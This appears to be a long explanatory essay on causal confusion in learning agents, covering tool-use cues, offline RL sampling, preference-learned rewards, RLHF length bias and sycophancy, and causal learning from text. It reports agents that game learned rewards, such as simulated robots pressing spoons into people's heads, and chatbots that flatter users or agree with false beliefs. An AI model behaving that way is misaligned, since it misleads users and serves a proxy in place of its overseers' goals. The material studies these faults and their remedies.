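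| Cue | Harder problems (DeepMath), without cue | With cue | Easier problems (GSM8K), without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| "Reference" label | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

The reward depended only on the final answer, and an agent can search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Accuracy on the easier problems was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, even though the agent searched about 45 times as often with the label. Training also included no mathematics problems with a cue, so it never exposed the mistake. The same thing happens in CoinRun when every coin is at the end of the level.

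Code-related cues on the mathematics problems had no comparable effect on Python use in factual questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue becomes attached to a tool only if the agent has learned to use the tool well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy in mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Their explanation is plausible, because a reward can strengthen a habit only if the habit leads to the reward. But the evidence compares only one task that improved with one that did not, and the tasks differ in other ways. The agent also seems to attach a cue to a tool more readily if the cue already suggests that tool. When the researchers put the code-related cues on the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

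Yang and colleagues removed the fault by rewarding the choice of tool as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The cue then changed the search rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy did not fall. Like the gaze recordings used to train cloned drivers, the second model's judgments add information about causes that the original training signal lacked.

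### Rare counterexamples in a fixed dataset

Sometimes the data already contain the revealing cases, but too few of them to have much influence. Gupta and colleagues studied this in offline learning, where the agent can't collect more data. They trained CQL, a standard method, on three datasets, each with a misleading feature that usually, but not always, coincided with the right action or the reward.

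The first dataset came from the traffic task, with an added tile in the corner of the image that turned yellow whenever the vehicle in front was stopped, much like a brake light. Following the tile gave the best action for 98% of the data points. Most of the exceptions came from a couple of the 7,000 episodes, in which the agent was first in the queue when the light turned red. The second dataset held 6,000 maze episodes with the goal in the top right corner and 200 with the goal at random. The third came from the racing game Enduro, with the previous action printed on the screen. Gupta and colleagues had tried printing the previous action in 20 Atari games but found clear confusion in only a few.

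Ordinary training draws data points uniformly, so it shows the network mostly cases in which the misleading feature works. Active sampling draws informative cases more often. Gupta and colleagues trained several Q-networks on the same data and measured how much they disagreed about an action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of the actions in situation s, weighted towards the better ones. Subtracting it removes differences that don't affect the choice of action, since one network may give every action a higher value than another network does. The chance of drawing a data point is proportional to the variance of A across the networks. Suppose 98 ordinary points have a variance of 0.01 each and two counterexamples have a variance of 0.49 each. Each group then has a total weight of 0.98, so the counterexamples make up half the draws instead of 2%.

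In the traffic task, uniform sampling needed four times as many training steps to reach the same performance when the yellow tile was present. With active sampling, the tile caused almost no delay. In the maze, active sampling matched the best result of uniform sampling in half the steps, though both ended with similar rewards. In Enduro, active sampling also raised the highest reward by about 40%, and even with 70% of the data it beat uniform sampling with all of it. Adding more data with the same imbalance would therefore be an inefficient remedy.

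Gupta and colleagues suggest that causal confusion may be mainly an artefact of optimisation. The traffic and maze results support this for datasets that contain counterexamples. The data, network and training objective stayed the same, and uniform sampling also eventually overcame much of the confusion. Early in training, common cases influence the network's adjustments most, so the network first learns whatever fits them. Rare cases gain influence only once the error on the common ones is close to zero.

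Stopping training early can therefore leave the agent confused. In the maze, performance with the usual goal levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps. Performance on a test set with the same mix of episodes as the training data would have levelled off then too, and a developer who stopped there would have kept a network that still went to the wrong place when the goal moved. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by testing the rare situations separately.

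Sometimes the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. In the earlier example of ten pedestrians, the brake-light rule was wrong on 2% of frames and the pedestrian rule on 3%, so longer training would still favour the brake-light rule. If training instead gave ten times as many draws to each of the 20 frames on which the brake-light rule fails, that rule would be wrong on 200 of every 1,180 draws, or 17%. The pedestrian rule would still be wrong on about 3%, assuming its errors are spread evenly. Active sampling can therefore change which rule fits best, as well as how quickly the network finds it.

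Active sampling cannot help if the dataset has no counterexamples or omits the cause, as the hospital records did. It also depends on a good measure of uncertainty. A group of three networks learned faster when Gupta and colleagues chose the data by the disagreement among ten networks instead of three. Choosing the points with the largest prediction error also worked well, but it took twice as long to compute in Enduro and gave less consistent results in the traffic task. It may also be less suitable for environments with random rewards, because the error on a random outcome stays high however long the network trains.

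## A learned reward that credits the wrong feature

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. For many tasks, nobody can write down a correct reward, such as a number for how gently a robot fed someone or how helpful a chatbot's answer was. People find it easier to say which of two attempts is better. Developers therefore collect such comparisons, train a network called a reward model to predict them, and train a policy to score highly on the reward model. If the reward model predicts people's preferences from the wrong feature, the policy learns to produce that feature.

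The usual formula for the predictions is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to attempt A over all its steps. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

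Suppose a feeding robot's reward model is r = a × (spoonfuls eaten) + b × (force on the person). In every preferred run, the person eats one spoonful and the spoon presses on their mouth with one unit of force. In every rejected run, the robot drops the food and touches nobody. The preferred run's reward is higher by a + b, so the comparisons constrain only the sum of the weights. The weights a = 4, b = 0 and a = 2, b = 2 fit equally well, and both rank every held-out pair of this kind correctly. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, favours the second choice because 2² + 2² is less than 4². With those weights, feeding someone properly gets a reward of 4, but pushing on their head with ten units of force and feeding them nothing gets 20.

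No recorded run contained such a push, but training a policy to maximise this reward involves searching for one. The same thing happens with language models. As *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains, optimisation moves a policy's answers away from those in the comparisons, so the reward model scores answers unlike any it was trained on.

### Robots that feed and scratch

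Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated robots in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. The other two main tasks are feeding a person with a spoon and repeatedly scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task comes with a hand-written true reward, which the experimenters hid from the learner. They used it to judge the final policies and to label the comparisons, so the labels were always correct.

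To get runs of varying quality, they took a well-trained policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. They then trained a reward model on pairs of these runs and a new policy on the reward model. The results with 52,326 comparisons per task were:

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
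|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

When scored on the true reward, the policies trained on the learned rewards averaged −27 in feeding and −47 in scratching, compared with 129 and 248 for policies trained on the true reward. The learned rewards ranked the bad policies above the good ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failure. In feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the policy that actually fed people scored 124.

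Tien and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that the failure persists whatever the amount of data. The success rate in feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but in itch scratching it never exceeded 1.3%. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward model was clearly wrong only with the smallest dataset.

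In the first version of the study, the feeding robot's learned reward was a simple linear model that gave a large weight to the force on the person. All the successful runs had involved some force, because the spoon touched the mouth, while in most failed runs the robot dropped the food or waved its arm without touching anyone. The resulting policy pressed the spoon against the person's head or torso. The scratching robot, whose model also rewarded force, pressed its tool against its own base.

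The final version of the study used a neural network and found a different error in the feeding task. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved in one direction relative to the mouth, so the robot pushed the spoon into, past and behind the head. A correct reward would rise until the spoon reached the mouth and then fall. The training runs seldom included spoon positions beyond the mouth, so a reward that kept rising fitted them well.

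### What made the confusion worse

Extra inputs hurt performance, as they did for the driver that could see the brake light. When Tien and colleagues gave a linear reward model only a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the mouth and the amount of food eaten, the feeding policy succeeded 99.7% of the time and the scratching policy 90.7%. Success fell as they added raw sensor readings, even though the model still had the hand-picked features. Removing the inputs that had no effect on the preferences generally helped, but it did not help the neural network in feeding, because its error involved the spoon's position, which does matter for feeding.

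Missing inputs also hurt the learned rewards. In the feeding task, the reward model had no input for where the food went, so it rewarded the robot for bringing the spoon to the mouth whether or not any food was still on it. In itch scratching, the model had all the low-level readings it needed but did not learn to combine them to detect a scratching motion. Adding an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred improved the policy drastically.

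When a simulated judge mislabelled just under 3% of pairs, the policy performed worse, and the drop was larger when distracting inputs were present. Ordinary tests could miss this. In the feeding task, the reward model trained on the noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward on the original runs than the one trained on clean labels, but it was further away in the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning.

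Larger reward models gave a similar result. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training runs (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233, where 0 means equivalent) but further from it on the situations the agent met during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). Results improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. These networks had at most a few hundred units per layer, so the result is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

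The method of producing the runs made little difference. Runs from half-trained policies gave no better results than runs with random actions mixed in. When people steered the robot to give varied examples, the reward model needed fewer runs but was still causally confused. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for entering situations unlike the training runs, as judged by a separate network. This did not help, because the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too.

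### Comparing the policy's own behaviour

One could reply that the comparisons were merely out of date. If the robot starts pressing on people's heads, someone can compare that run with a proper feeding run and say which is better. In the invented example, the model with a = b = 2 scores the pressing run 20 and the feeding run 4, so it gives the correct answer a probability of about one in nine million, and the label produces a large correction. The model ranks the pair correctly only if a + b > 10b, which means that a must be more than nine times b.

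Tien and colleagues tried this over 50 rounds. In each round, they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, added the results to the dataset, and trained the reward model and policy further. The reward model still ranked held-out pairs well, but the policy still did badly on the true reward. Fresh comparisons therefore don't guarantee a fix. But each round only briefly retrained an already confused model and policy, and the old comparisons stayed in the dataset, so a more thorough procedure might have worked.

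There is also evidence that new comparisons can reduce reward confusion when they are well chosen. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), Chen, Toyer and Shkurti request comparisons where the reward model is uncertain and use transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). This reduced confusion on a small benchmark they built for the purpose. Like active sampling in offline learning, the method focuses on cases that can distinguish between competing explanations. It can fail if the model is confidently wrong, and any method of this kind needs a judge who can tell which attempt is better.

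### Long answers and agreeable answers

Chatbot developers use the same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model. Better answers are often longer because they contain more information, so length can mislead the reward model as force did in the feeding task.

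*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the scores rose strongly with length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) found in three settings that most of the reward gained during RLHF came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting model. The paper traced the problem mainly to the reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the answers of a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, grew towards the maximum length the model could produce.

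Agreement with the user also correlates with an answer being preferred. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and others which found that human judges were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for a reward model sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement, a tendency known as sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users excessively.

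Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases it. In the ideal case, RLHF reweights the starting model's answers y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

A larger β means stronger optimisation. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, so the model agrees 54% of the time with β = 1 and 76% with β = 2. If corrections scored higher, the same optimisation would make agreement rarer.

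Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding false suggestions to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

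They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. In the example above, this penalty is one point, which returns the rate to 30%. They have not tested the penalty in training. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy might learn to fool that detector.

### Correct preferences and a wrong inference

Shapira and colleagues blame the human judges, who may reward an answer for being supportive or for repeating a mistake the judges share. If so, the reward model has correctly learned the judges' preferences, but those preferences are the wrong target, and more comparisons from the same judges would only confirm them. In the robot experiments, by contrast, every label was correct, but the reward model learned the wrong reward from them. Length bias can arise either way, since judges may prefer length itself,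 or the reward model may credit length when judges preferred thorough answers that happened to be long.

Moya, Semendinger, Lin and Thornley (2026) prove that collecting more correct preferences does not necessarily solve the second problem. They summarise the work in a post, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*. Their theorem covers RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes the weights only moderately, a nuisance feature keeps some weight even with unlimited data.

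A learned reward can credit the wrong feature partly because, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains, the first training update gives weight to any feature whose average differs between preferred and rejected answers. If preferred answers are longer on average, length gains weight, whatever caused the preference. A nuisance feature can also gain weight by correlating with the features that matter.

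Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in nuisance features, and labels the winner at random. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on such a pair is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m = 0, and rises to 1.13 when m = 2. The model can lower it only by giving less weight to whatever distinguishes the two answers. Since the answers are equally good, the weights on real quality don't change. Nobody has to name the nuisance features, as long as the tied answers differ in them.

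In one experiment, a neural network learned from comparisons in which irrelevant features correlated with quality, then was tested on pairs in which that correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs. In another experiment, a small language model learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as the street number, tracked the hotel's real merits almost perfectly. When the test reversed this correlation, the model was 64% accurate after ordinary training and 87% accurate after training with ties whose options differed strongly in the irrelevant details. On ordinary test questions, it was 92% accurate either way.

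Some ties are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on the ordinary comparisons, then choose the ties on which its two scores differ most, because these show that it relies on something irrelevant. In a similar hotel task with the correlations reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

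In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled the features. With real answers, someone has to find pairs that are equal in quality, and a judge who is fooled by a confident tone will mark unequal pairs as equal. Tie training addresses the wrong inferences a reward model draws from accurate labels, but it does not correct the judge's errors.

### Adding reasons and altered answers

Comparisons can also include the reason one attempt was preferred, as they do in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulated tasks, a robot must pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always has the same colour during training, and the test swaps the colours.

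The reason is a phrase such as "the cube is larger", which a language encoder turns into a vector ψ. The method splits the reward model's representation φ of a run into a part along ψ and a remainder:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_along

Training requires the part along ψ to explain the preference and discourages the remainder from doing so. The table shows how often reward models that received camera images ranked a pair correctly after the colour swap:

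| Reward model | Pick | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 96.0% | 98.0% |

Before the swap, the single-task models had scored 83.3% and 100%. Part of the improvement comes from training on several tasks, because the larger cube is red in two of them and blue in the other two. The model can learn from the reasons that the same property matters in all four tasks, and only size fits all four. If the larger cube had always been red, the phrase alone might not have been enough, since the model would still have had to learn which visible property "larger" refers to.

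When the inputs were sensor readings instead of images, the method still reached 78.3% on the picking task with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, while a single-task model without reasons reached 54.0%. Methods that did not use reasons this way barely improved when the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000. However, a program wrote all the reasons, and Hwang and colleagues note that human reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain.

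*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to edit chatbot answers. The language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To weaken the influence of style, the method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it.

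They tested the method, called Crome, on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. These are the percentages for a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs:

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
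| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

The gain was largest in safety, while Crome did slightly worse than RRM on both chat sets. On a benchmark that rewords or reformats the questions and answers without changing their meaning, another version of Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy still fell 19.8% from its RewardBench level, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

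GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked as the best of 32. It preferred Crome's pick in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases. Picking from 32 answers is also a much weaker test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, which can steer a policy towards answers that the original model would almost never write.

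Other methods change the training objective instead of the data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal penalty that reduces the preference for long answers, and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a fixed deduction for length. A fixed deduction would have increased the bias of the ordinary reward models for mathematical reasoning in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), because they already gave longer answers lower scores.

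## Can a model learn how to act by watching?

A large language model does most of its learning in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text. It takes no actions at this stage. Developers then use it to write programs, advise people and operate other software, where its outputs become actions. In 2022 some AI safety researchers argued that pretraining leaves a model causally confused no matter how large the network is or how much text it is trained on. Their argument uses the earlier example of shorts and ice cream, but with records from more than one town.

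Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and on 25% of other days, and the model has no weather data. Its best forecast for a person in shorts is then

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × P(sun | shorts) + 0.25 × P(no sun | shorts).

This comes to 0.835 in a town where 90% of shorts-wearing days are sunny, and 0.445 in a town where only 30% are. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearing days from the two towns learns the average, 0.64, which is wrong in both. Training on a hundred times as many days from each town would still give 0.64. Adding records from a third town would pull the forecast towards that town's rate and might make it worse for the other two.

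The researchers' formula contains a mistake. They weighted the two rates by P(Z), the share of all days that are sunny, but a forecast based on seeing shorts needs P(Z | X), the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny. Weighting by P(Z) produces the adjustment formula, which gives the purchase rate if everybody wore shorts. The argument still holds after the correction because both shares change with the climate.

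Greater variety in the data therefore helps only if the mixture happens to match the place where the model will be used, or if the records include the town's name. If they do, the model could learn to forecast 0.835 for one town and 0.445 for the other. That would correct its forecasts, but training it only to forecast would still do little to teach it that handing out shorts has almost no effect on sales in either town.

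The rest of the argument extends the example to text. Text mostly leaves out the causes of what people write, so no model can predict it perfectly, and training never reaches the zero error that might force the model to learn the correct causal structure. Training instead favours any correlation that lowers the average error. Once the model acts, it creates situations that the text doesn't cover, where some of these correlations fail. The model may then perform badly, or it may competently pursue the wrong thing, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. The researchers thought causal confusion was most likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts, and least likely to stop them from becoming highly competent. Models have since become highly competent, which is consistent with that ranking but doesn't show how they reason.

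One of their illustrations was weaker than the argument. When asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, the image generator DALL-E 2 drew a red sign in eight of ten pictures. But the request stated the colour, so no cause was hidden. A critic offered a narrower explanation. The component that matched pictures with captions had rarely had to tell similar captions apart in training, and more practice would probably fix the fault. If so, the problem was that counterexamples were rare, as with the yellow tile in the traffic task.

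*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* applies this argument to reports that larger base models were bringing smaller gains than people had hoped. It suggests that developers were scaling the wrong thing, because a model that interacts with users needs P(X | do(A)), the consequences of its own action A, but static data provide only P(X | Y).

### Why text may be different

Text is full of explanations, which a diary of clothes and purchases lacks. People write that the moon causes the tides and that tiny organisms cause mould, and they write textbooks on why correlation is not causation. A model that predicts this text well has to learn some of what it explains. People also learn most of their science by reading, not by running controlled trials.

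The researchers accepted part of this reply. They expected models to learn to imitate talk about causes, which takes some causal reasoning, but they doubted that a reasonable amount of scaling would make the skill robust. They also distinguished what a model can state from what its internal computation relies on. A model might explain that shorts don't cause ice cream sales, yet suggest shorts when its task is to sell ice cream. Others pointed out that babies learn about causes by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, which a text model cannot do. That experience probably teaches simple physics better than statistics, since adults who have had plenty of it still mistake correlations for causes.

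A different reply is that a large network can infer the variable that nobody recorded. Suppose the diary also mentions sunscreen, which the person uses on 80% of sunny days and 10% of others, whatever the clothes. On a day with both shorts and sunscreen, the chance of sun in the greyer town rises from 0.3 to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77,

and the forecast rises from 0.445 to 0.75. In the sunnier town, the same steps give 0.89. The gap between the towns shrinks from 0.39 to 0.14, and a few more clues would nearly close it. A long document usually holds many such clues about its writer and setting, so this reply has real force against the claim about forecasts.

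The researchers answered that static data can suggest a hidden variable but cannot confirm which variable it is or what value it has. The critic had cited Mendel, who discovered hereditary factors long before anyone could alter them directly, but the researchers pointed out that he could manipulate inheritance through breeding experiments. Their answer claims too much for the sunscreen example, where a good guess at the weather is enough. It is more convincing for a seller, because clues help only if they come from the world rather than from the seller's own recommendations. If the seller recommends both shorts and sunscreen and the person complies, neither is evidence of sunshine any longer. A model that still counts them as evidence makes the same mistake as the imitator of a better-informed expert.

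A third reply is that models might drop spurious shortcuts as they grow and compress their data better. One causal model can account for many correlations at once, while each shortcut has to be stored separately and explains little. The researchers called this view speculative but didn't dismiss it. Some evidence for it comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and others trained a network only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. But the list of moves fully determines an Othello board, so no relevant cause was hidden from the network. The result shows that a predictor can build a model of what produced its data, but not that it will do so when the data leave out a cause.

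The last reply is that training by acting can repair whatever pretraining gets wrong. The researchers regarded this as the most important open question and were unsure whether a modest amount of further training would override correlations built into a pretrained network. Further training on static records from the new setting would not be enough, because the model would only learn the correlations of that setting.

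### Learning to experiment from an expert's records

An agent can watch somebody else act, although the debate treats watching and acting as alternatives. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading about earlier experiments. They distinguish the facts about an environment from the method for finding them. The agent must discover the facts about a new environment for itself, by intervening in it, but the method can stay the same across environments, so an agent might learn it from a record of earlier experiments.

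The simplest environment has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changes in every episode. Each variable depends on its causes plus some noise. For the first five steps, the agent can set one variable at a time to 4 or −4 and see what happens to the others. A cue then indicates a goal variable, and the agent earns more reward the higher it pushes that variable. The recorded expert sets each variable once, in order from a random starting point, and then takes the best action for the goal. The agent learns by behavioural cloning from these records and never acts during training.

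In all 1,277 graph structures used for training, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although the two could correlate through a common cause. In the test, the strongest influence on E ran through D. An agent that had only learned facts from the records would have concluded that setting D would not raise E. The trained agent still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's much better than four simpler rules did. Two of these rules relied on which experiment had produced the highest value or the largest change, and the other two relied on correlations.

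Cloning succeeded here because the experiments reveal nearly everything the expert needs for its final choice, and the agent has their results too. It failed for the imitator who had to find a prize in one of two boxes because the expert in that case knew where the prize was without looking. The experiments also follow a fixed order from a random start, so the choice of experiment carries no information about the graph, and an agent that mistakes its own experiment for an expert's is not misled. Lampinen and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with Ortega and colleagues' claim that recordings cannot, in general, teach an agent to imitate an expert with hidden knowledge.

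The agent needed to act during the test to perform well. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the five experimental steps from both training and testing, performance fell sharply. Replacing them with five passive observations helped a little but still left the agent far behind. The agent had learned from the records how to use interventions, which was of little use when it could not intervene.

The agent also needed to train on a wide range of causal structures. When further restrictions cut the number of graph structures from 1,277 to 428, it generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit. This happened even though the agent never ran out of new episodes, since each structure can have endlessly many different weights. The strategy held up better when the form of the relationships changed. Agents trained only on linear graphs still earned over 75% of the maximum reward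 on non-linear ones.

Scientists in a real laboratory first decide which factors might matter, because testing every variable would be impractical. A harder version of the experiment had ten variables and a cue marking the five relevant ones, and the expert experimented only on those five. Lampinen and colleagues kept some sets of five out of the training data. When given one of these new sets, the agent soon learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone.

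### When an explanation picks out the cause

In the next environment, the agent must work out the cause from images. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and in each episode only one of these properties matters. The agent earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in that property. It first has three trials with a magic wand, which can change one feature of an object. If the agent makes one object the only square and picking it up brings a reward, then shape matters. In the final trial the wand is gone, and the agent must choose among objects that are each unique in a different way.

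Agents learned this task much better when they were also trained to predict a short written explanation of each result, such as that shape was the relevant property and this object was the only square one. They could then handle new combinations of features, as well as starting arrangements harder than any in the records.

Explanations had an even larger effect when the data could not distinguish the possible causes at all. In these records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture together, so any of the three could have been the reason for the reward. When a test separated the three properties, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and agents trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. An explanation can thus supply the kind of information that the CoinRun agents lacked because the coin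 was always in the same position. The danger is that a false explanation would have steered the agents just as reliably as a true one, because nothing in the records could contradict it.

Lampinen and colleagues then turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. The prompt contained four example games in which the relevant property was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. The model had to play a new game in which the third property mattered. It chose which object to change and how, received the result, and then picked an object. It succeeded with the new property only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it was most reliable with both. Its success rate remained far above chance when an unexpected fourth object appeared in the final trial.

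This is a more demanding test than asking a model whether smoking causes cancer, which it can answer by repeating what it has read. Some critics hold that language models can only recite causal facts in this way. Chinchilla could not have read beforehand which property would matter in a new game. But its success depended on careful preparation. For each condition, the researchers tried ten candidate prompts on 20 games with the familiar properties and kept the best one. The demonstrator also had to test colour, shape and texture every time. When it stopped as soon as it had found the answer, the model did drastically worse at games where texture mattered. Texture came last in the order, so those examples never showed a texture test or two failures in a row. The model seems to have relied more on a procedure it had been shown in full than on a general idea of how to experiment.

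### Why a record of an experiment is special

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that any system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passively received data can still describe interventions. The results in a scientific paper come from an experiment even if the reader did not run it, and the internet contains many reports of experiments, including everyday ones such as people's accounts of debugging a program.

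The first section's figures show the difference. On ordinary days, 365 of 500 days in shorts brought a sale, a rate of 0.73. Suppose the diary also covers 1,000 days on which the person let a coin decide between shorts and trousers. About 225 of the 500 coin-chosen days in shorts brought a sale, a rate of 0.45. If the diary mentions the coin, a model that only predicts can learn both rates, and

P(ice cream | shorts, a coin decided) = P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.45.

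The interventional probability is now an ordinary conditional probability, which a model can learn by prediction. If the diary doesn't mention the coin, the model can't tell the two kinds of day apart and learns 590/1,000 = 0.59, which is wrong for both purposes.

Even a model that has learned both rates can use the wrong one. When the model itself suggests shorts, the day resembles a coin day, because the suggestion does not depend on the weather. But a model trained to continue diaries may treat the shorts as the person's own choice and predict 0.73. So the text must make clear which actions were interventions, and the model must treat its own actions as interventions. The expert's records in Lampinen and colleagues' environments meet the first condition, since every action in them is an intervention. Ordinary text may not meet it, because a writer who says that a treatment worked may not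 say why the patient received it.

Lampinen and colleagues list other limits. Their graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the agents had exactly the right inputs and outputs for the number of variables. The researchers do not claim that watching is as good as acting, and they expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

### What a robust agent must have learned

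These experiments show that some agents can acquire causal strategies. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The result doesn't depend on the agent's design or training.

The agent in the theorem makes a decision D, and its utility U depends on D and on some variables in the environment. It may observe only a few of those variables. A shift changes one or more of them by a fixed rule, such as setting a variable to a value, adding a constant to it or switching yes and no. A mixture applies different shifts with chosen probabilities. The agent receives a description of the shift and must choose well without practising in the new conditions. Giving the agent this description makes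 the theorem stronger, because coping with unannounced shifts is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.

The setting is limited to decisions that don't affect the environmental variables that determine the utility, as when a doctor's diagnosis leaves the disease unchanged. It also excludes tasks where one decision rule is best in every environment, because an agent could follow that rule without knowing anything about the environment.

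The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices by finding the exact point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a stallholder can offer a customer either ice cream or soup, and earns 1 if the customer wants what is offered and 0 otherwise. Somebody then gives everyone shorts, whatever the weather. A customer now wants ice cream with probability 0.45, so a good stallholder offers soup.

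That choice alone reveals only that the stallholder's estimate is below one half. To find the number, mix in a second intervention. With probability q, customers just get the shorts. Otherwise, somebody also makes them want ice cream. The chance that a customer wants ice cream is then

0.45q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.55q.

Ice cream is the better offer when q is small, and soup when q is close to 1. The two are equally good when 1 − 0.55q = 0.5, so an optimal stallholder switches at q = 0.909. An observer who knows the payoffs, but nothing about customers, can raise q until the switch occurs and then calculate

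P(wants ice cream | do(shorts)) = 1 − 0.5/0.909 = 0.45.

Repeating the procedure with trousers gives the same switching point, so the observer learns that clothes have no effect. A confused stallholder who expected 0.73 for shorts would never switch to soup. At q = 1, that stallholder would earn an average of 0.45 per customer instead of 0.55, a regret of 0.1.

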